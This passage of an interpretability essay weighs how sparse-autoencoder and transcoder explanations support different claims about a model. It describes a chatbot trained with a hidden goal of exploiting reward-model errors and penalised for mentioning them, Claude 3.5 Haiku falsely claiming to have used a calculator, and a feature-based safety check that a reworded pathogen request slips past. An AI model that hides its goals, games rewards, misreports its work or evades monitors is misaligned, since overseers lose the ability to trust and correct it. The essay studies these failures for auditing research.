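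*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies criteria from the philosophy of science to interpretability methods. It counts simplicity among the most important and distinguishes three measures of it. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation posits, conciseness is its description length, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that would generate it. The paper classes the sparsity of SAEs as a measure of parsimony. Global size is also a count of things posited, so two researchers could both appeal to parsimony and prefer different explanations.

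They also give a formula for unification, which is the average, over the data that an explanation E leads one to expect, of

log₂ [ P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …) ],

where the x's are observations. (The paper doesn't fix the base of the logarithm, and base 2 gives the answer in bits.) Suppose E states that a model will either refuse two prompts or answer both, with equal chances. Each prompt alone has a one-half chance of a refusal, so the bottom of the fraction is ¼ for either outcome. E gives each outcome a probability of ½, so the ratio is 2 and the unification is one bit. If E instead consists of unrelated accounts of the two prompts, the ratio is 1 and the unification is zero, however good each account is.

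This captures the complaint about long lists of local explanations, but the measure can't distinguish a theory that predicts every answer with certainty from a list that does the same. Both would have a unification of zero, because all the probabilities in the ratio would be 1.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give SAEs some credit for using the same dictionary to explain all the activations at a layer, but rate them poorly on unification. They object that engineers tend to enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without a clear justification. An explanation that is so easy to adjust can fit almost anything. They also rate circuits poorly on unification, because researchers mostly study each circuit alone and pay little attention to how circuits relate. They compare counting up a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved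 or interact. Biologists needed such catalogues, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that sciences begin with them, but they object to stopping there.

They are more hopeful about compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a formal proof of a lower bound on the model's accuracy. One such proof runs the model on every possible input. It gives the exact accuracy but is impractically long, because a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens. A good explanation shortens the proof by covering many inputs in one step. The method would therefore favour explanations that are short over all inputs, and it would provide a guarantee like that of the four-colour proof, which a dictionary lacks. As of 2025, however, nobody knew how to get informative results from this method for much larger models.

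### What is left to disagree about

The two sides can agree on a lot. *Muddy understanding* (Wilkenfeld 2017) treats accuracy and intelligibility as separate scales for judging understanding. A huge dictionary may do well on accuracy while a one-page summary does well on intelligibility, and we need not decide which is real understanding. Most people would presumably accept that someone can understand one run of a system without understanding the system. *Compressing Graphs* sketches an account that combines compression with a grasp of how the parts form a whole. On this account, what a person understands has the form of a graph that she can compress.

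The remaining disagreement is about the researcher with the perfect dictionary. If its parts add up, she can explain any run correctly after looking up the features. If understanding is compression, she understands the model only as far as she has a short account of it in her head, and if no short account exists, perhaps nobody can understand the model well. If understanding is the ability to deal with cases as they arise, she understands the model in the way the tax lawyer understands tax law.

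The compression view seems closer to the truth here. Before opening the code, the tax lawyer can usually tell a client roughly what the answer will be and which details it depends on, while the researcher may not be able to do the same for a new kind of prompt. A researcher who could would understand the model on both views. One could test this by giving one group of people the explanations of a hundred prompts and another group only the prompts and answers, then asking both groups to predict the model's answers to new prompts. If the first group did no better, they would have learned about those hundred prompts but little about the model.

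## Which kind of sparsity each interpretability claim needs

Nobody can read a whole dictionary of features, but how much this matters depends on what a researcher wants to claim. In a table with a row for each input and a column for each feature, "Haiku answered 'Austin' because its 'Texas' features were active" is a claim about one row. "Haiku has no mechanism for deceiving its users" is a claim about every row and column, and about whatever the table leaves out. Most claims in interpretability fall between these two.

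| Claim | What has to hold |
| --- | --- |
| Why the model gave this output | Few parts are active on this input, and they leave little unexplained |
| What a feature represents | The label fits wherever the feature fires |
| How the model does a task | The same parts recur across the task and still work when combined |
| What an edit will do | The edited part has no unknown effects on other inputs |
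| How the model will behave on new kinds of input | The parts keep their roles outside the tested data |
| The model has no mechanism of some kind | Nothing relevant is missing from the dictionary or hidden in the error |

### Why the model gave this output

A good explanation of one output must be faithful to what the model did and have few enough active parts for a person to read. The size of the dictionary doesn't matter, because deleting every feature that was inactive on the prompt would leave the attribution graph's nodes and edges unchanged. Similarly, the rejected loan applicant can learn which facts counted against her without knowing how many coefficients the bank's model has.

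Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and told it that the user had calculated the answer by hand as 4. Haiku can't compute this cosine directly, but it wrote out a calculation in which the cosine came to 0.8. The graph showed that Haiku got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4" and "divide by 5" in Haiku itself moved its answer away from 0.8. The explanation used a few groups of features, and the experiment tested them directly.

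It's harder to show that Haiku didn't do something, even on one prompt. When Haiku got a similar problem without a hint, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so Haiku was probably guessing, but Lindsey and colleagues say they can't rule out a calculation that their method missed. Showing that a hint caused an answer requires only the relevant part of the graph to be right, but showing that Haiku calculated nothing also requires that the error terms don't hide a calculation.

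The labels in a graph also rest on other inputs, so the numbers describe one row of the table, but the words describe columns.

### What a feature represents

The evidence for a label has to come from many inputs, including the kinds people will give the model. An audit of a deliberately misaligned model shows why. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second AI that imitates human judgements of their answers. Anthropic made up 52 errors that reward models might make and built a chatbot whose hidden goal was to exploit them. Because the researchers knew the goal, they could check whether an audit found it. They trained the chatbot on documents that described the errors as findings of a fictional study, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them and penalised it for mentioning them.

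Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this chatbot, using the documents and ordinary text but no conversations. One feature fired almost only on passages about the made-up study or the errors it described. When they tested this feature on 100 short questions and statements, it fired on all of them if they were formatted as conversations between a human and an assistant, but on only one without the formatting. Five related features each fired on between 19% and 100% of the conversations and on at most 3% of the unformatted texts.

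A researcher who looked only at the training text would have concluded that this feature was rare and concerned an obscure study, but it was always on in conversations. A firing frequency therefore means little without knowing which inputs it was measured on.

Suppressing these features also changed the chatbot's behaviour. One of the made-up errors was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The chatbot was never trained to write such verses but often did, and suppression cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. When a user asked about law schools, 42% of the chatbot's sampled answers ended by recommending a call to the emergency services, and 56% ended by recommending voting. With the features suppressed, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.

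The features for the hidden goal explained less when the chatbot named chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup. Most of the push towards "chocolate" came from other pathways, probably because the chatbot's training had directly rewarded chocolate in recipes. Someone who monitored only those features would have missed most of the cause.

This is an impressive result, but the researchers had planted the goal, and the training documents described it plainly. If no text described a model's goal, the dictionary might not have a feature this easy to recognise.

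### Discovering a concept and acting on a known one

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. They call a concept unknown if the researcher can't say in advance that it will answer her question. For example, she may be familiar with surprise without knowing that it makes people click on headlines.

Peng and colleagues use the distinction between known and unknown concepts to reconcile conflicting results. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used SAE features didn't beat classifiers that used the model's activations directly. In another, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE. Prompting and further training also worked better than SAEs for making a model write about a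 given concept. In all these tests, the concept was known beforehand. SAEs succeeded on open questions, such as which concepts predict the popularity of headlines or which ones Haiku uses to add numbers. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some newer results with known concepts are more positive.

A detector has to work on every relevant input, so a "starts with S" feature that doesn't fire on "short" is a bad detector. Someone looking for new ideas can still learn a lot from that feature. She will miss some discoveries because some features are missing from the dictionary, but that doesn't invalidate the ones she makes.

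A longer dictionary does, however, lead to more false discoveries. If she tests 25,000 features against the popularity of headlines and accepts every result with a p-value below 0.05, she should expect about 1,250 false discoveries if no feature has any real effect. This is true even if only a few features are active on each headline, so she has to confirm her findings on new data.

### How the model does a task

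A short explanation of one answer may not describe how the model does the task. Bushnaq and colleagues split Goodfire's small model into parts. After the text "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. They found a graph of 14 parts that predicts this bracket correctly when all the other parts are off, but it fails completely when an optimiser sets the strengths of the other parts to do as much damage as possible. For the same bracket at an earlier point in the text, a graph built to withstand such an optimiser had 162 parts.

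The 14 parts usefully summarize this prediction. The claim that the model closes angle brackets this way in general would require the same parts to recur on other texts and to keep working when the parts for those texts are also on. The addition study met much of this standard because the researchers could run all 10,000 problems.

Feature splitting can hide a shared mechanism, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the amount of generalisation they find as a lower bound. If two graphs share no features, that is weak evidence that the model handled the prompts differently.

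### What an edit will do

An edit affects every input on which the edited part does anything, so a claim about the edit's effects concerns a whole column. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make Goodfire's model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with an "o" after the colon or other first character. They couldn't change how the model treats all colons, since most colons don't begin emoticons. They found six parts in one weight matrix that were active on the first characters of emoticons and hardly anywhere else.

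Bushnaq and colleagues kept the direction v that one part reads and replaced the direction u that it writes, which turned the matrix W into

W′ = W − (u + αô)vᵀ,

where ô is the direction that makes the model predict "o" and α sets the strength. On a token with activations x, this adds −α(v · x) units in the direction ô. The minus sign is there because v · x is negative on emoticons.

Suppose α is 3 and v · x is −2 on an emoticon and −0.05 on an unrelated token. The edit adds 6 units towards "o" on the emoticon and 0.15 on the other token. So the edit can have small effects on tokens where the model doesn't need the part. L0 doesn't include these effects, so one has to measure them over the whole dataset.

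Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the predictions changed on the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and on all other tokens where the part was unneeded. They compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the nearby tokens less than the manual edit did, but it did not disturb the dataset as a whole less. With 947, it disturbed both less. They call the emoticon example "cherry picked" because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to emoticons, and they note that this was the first interpretable way of editing they tried.

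Removing a behaviour would be harder than adding one. Adding the surprised face required changing only one of the six parts, but stopping the model from predicting emoticons would have required finding every part that contributes, and being confident that the list was complete.

### How the model will behave on new kinds of input

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests whether explanations stay the same when the input is reworded. Ladner and Althoff replaced words with synonyms or had a language model rephrase the whole sentence, then compared the 20 most active features before and after. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of 20 that share 11 features score 11/29, or about 0.38.

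| Model and dictionary | Overlap after replacing one word | Overlap after rephrasing the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |

For GPT-2's SAE, replacing one word with a synonym changed nearly half of the top features, averaged over layers. In one example, an SAE-based safety check would have blocked a request about cultivating a pathogen but let a paraphrase through, because the paraphrase's top features concerned workplace culture.

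Some of these changes may be accurate, because the model's computation can change with the wording. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed in 21% of the one-word replacements. But a safety check based on these features would be unreliable whether or not the changes are accurate.

Ladner and Althoff also used a verification program to calculate an upper limit on an SAE's reconstruction error over all combinations of synonyms for a sentence. When they retrained an SAE for GPT-2 taking this limit into account, the limit fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81% to 13.9. Yet they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that rewording would not move them out of the top 20. The explanations became shorter and more faithful, but most of their features could still change with the wording. The guarantees cover only one layer at a time because the verification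 program can't yet handle a whole language model.

### That the model has no mechanism of a given kind

Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 prompts, reads a short and accurate explanation of each, and never sees a feature for deception. A mechanism that operates on one prompt in 100,000 would have a 90% chance of never operating in her tests. If it did operate, the dictionary might have no feature for it, just as the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had none for many London boroughs. The mechanism would then be in the error terms or spread over features with innocent labels. None of this would make the explanations longer, so a low L0 doesn't help her rule the mechanism out.

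Lindsey and colleagues say there is a significant chance that their method would miss an important problem. In a formal safety case, finding nothing would be "a very modest update against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous". A calculation shows how modest. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous mechanism, and that her method would find it a quarter of the time. If she finds nothing, the probability falls only to

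(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 7.7%.

If the method found such mechanisms 95% of the time, the probability would fall to about 0.6%. We therefore need to know the detection rate, which we can estimate only by planting many kinds of mechanisms. Anthropic planted one, a hidden goal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly if they rest on incomplete understanding.

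A small dictionary helps with claims of absence, because checking them means searching the whole dictionary. At one minute each, a person could read the labels of all the live parts of Goodfire's model in about four weeks. Decomposing the weights also helps, because the parts and the remainder add up exactly to the network, so a mechanism can't be missing altogether. It can still be hidden in parts with incomplete labels, which is a real concern because supposedly unneeded parts drastically changed the output in tests of Goodfire's decomposition.

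### Proofs about every input

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to guarantee claims about all inputs. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models were right on 99.92% of sequences on average. Each model gives larger numbers more attention (about 3.4 times more for each step up) and copies the number that gets the most.

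The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences. Because these models have a simple structure, Gross and colleagues could show that a model is right on the sequence 5, 40, 12, 7 if it is right on simpler ones like 5, 40, 5, 7 and 12, 40, 12, 7. These have the same largest and last numbers but at most one other number. Checking only these simpler sequences reduces the computation by a factor of about 4 million.

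Whatever the proof doesn't examine in detail has to take its worst possible value, so shorter proofs usually guarantee less. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation to avoid checking every triple of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
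| The same, with cruder estimates of the unexplained part | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Crude approximations of several matrices | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The last proof is correct but useless. Several kinds of short proof gave tighter guarantees for models that fitted the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were the same length. So under this method, faithfulness counts as well as brevity.

Even with a proven average accuracy of 95.3%, the model could do anything on about 790,000 sequences. A guarantee of average accuracy doesn't rule out a rare harmful behaviour, so claiming that the model has no such behaviour would need a different theorem.

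The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. If each layer adds an error of at most 0.01 and can double any error it receives, the error after ten layers is at most 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 10.23, about a thousand times the limit for one layer. In practice, the errors mostly cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short explanation of why they cancel, in which case a proof has to assume that they don't.

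*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later extended the method somewhat. It studied small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the symmetries of a shape, and found that its new explanation gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds than earlier ones.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a dictionary whose features each reconstruct several layers. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the error was small enough for a useful guarantee about a single MLP layer but too large for one about the whole model.

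Much of that error comes from features that act on the same neuron, because the proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron on each token and treats the rest as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied 30% of the total on average. A training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature retained 63% of what a crosscoder trained with this penalty recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. So a short proof also needs few features per neuron, which L0 doesn't determine.

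### What to report beside L0

A reader who wants to know which of these claims an explanation supports needs four more pieces of information:

- **Features in use.** This is the number that ever fire, with the size of the dictionary, the size of the sample and the threshold for counting a feature as active.
- **The distribution of firing frequencies.** An average is no use here, because it is just L0 divided by the length of the dictionary.
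- **The share of behaviour left unexplained.** This should include the loss when the explanation replaces the part of the model it describes, preferably converted into an equivalent amount of training, and a worst-case figure if the researchers claim that explanations add up.
- **The inputs covered.** The researchers should say what kinds of text they used and how much, and whether it included conversations if the model is a chatbot.

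The distribution of firing frequencies is probably the least familiar item on the list. Take the made-up dictionary of a million features in which the r-th most common fires on 1/(2r) of all tokens:

| Share of tokens on which a feature fires | Number of features | Active on an average token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1% | 50 | 2.25 |
| 0.01% to 1% | 4,950 | 2.30 |
| Less than 0.01% | 995,000 | 2.65 |

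One dictionary has a million features and an L0 of 7.2, meaning that 7.2 features are active on an average token. A person who learned its 5,000 most common features would recognise 63% of the active ones and have to look up the rest. If all million features fired equally often, the L0 could be the same, but learning 5,000 of them would let her recognise only 0.5% of the active features.
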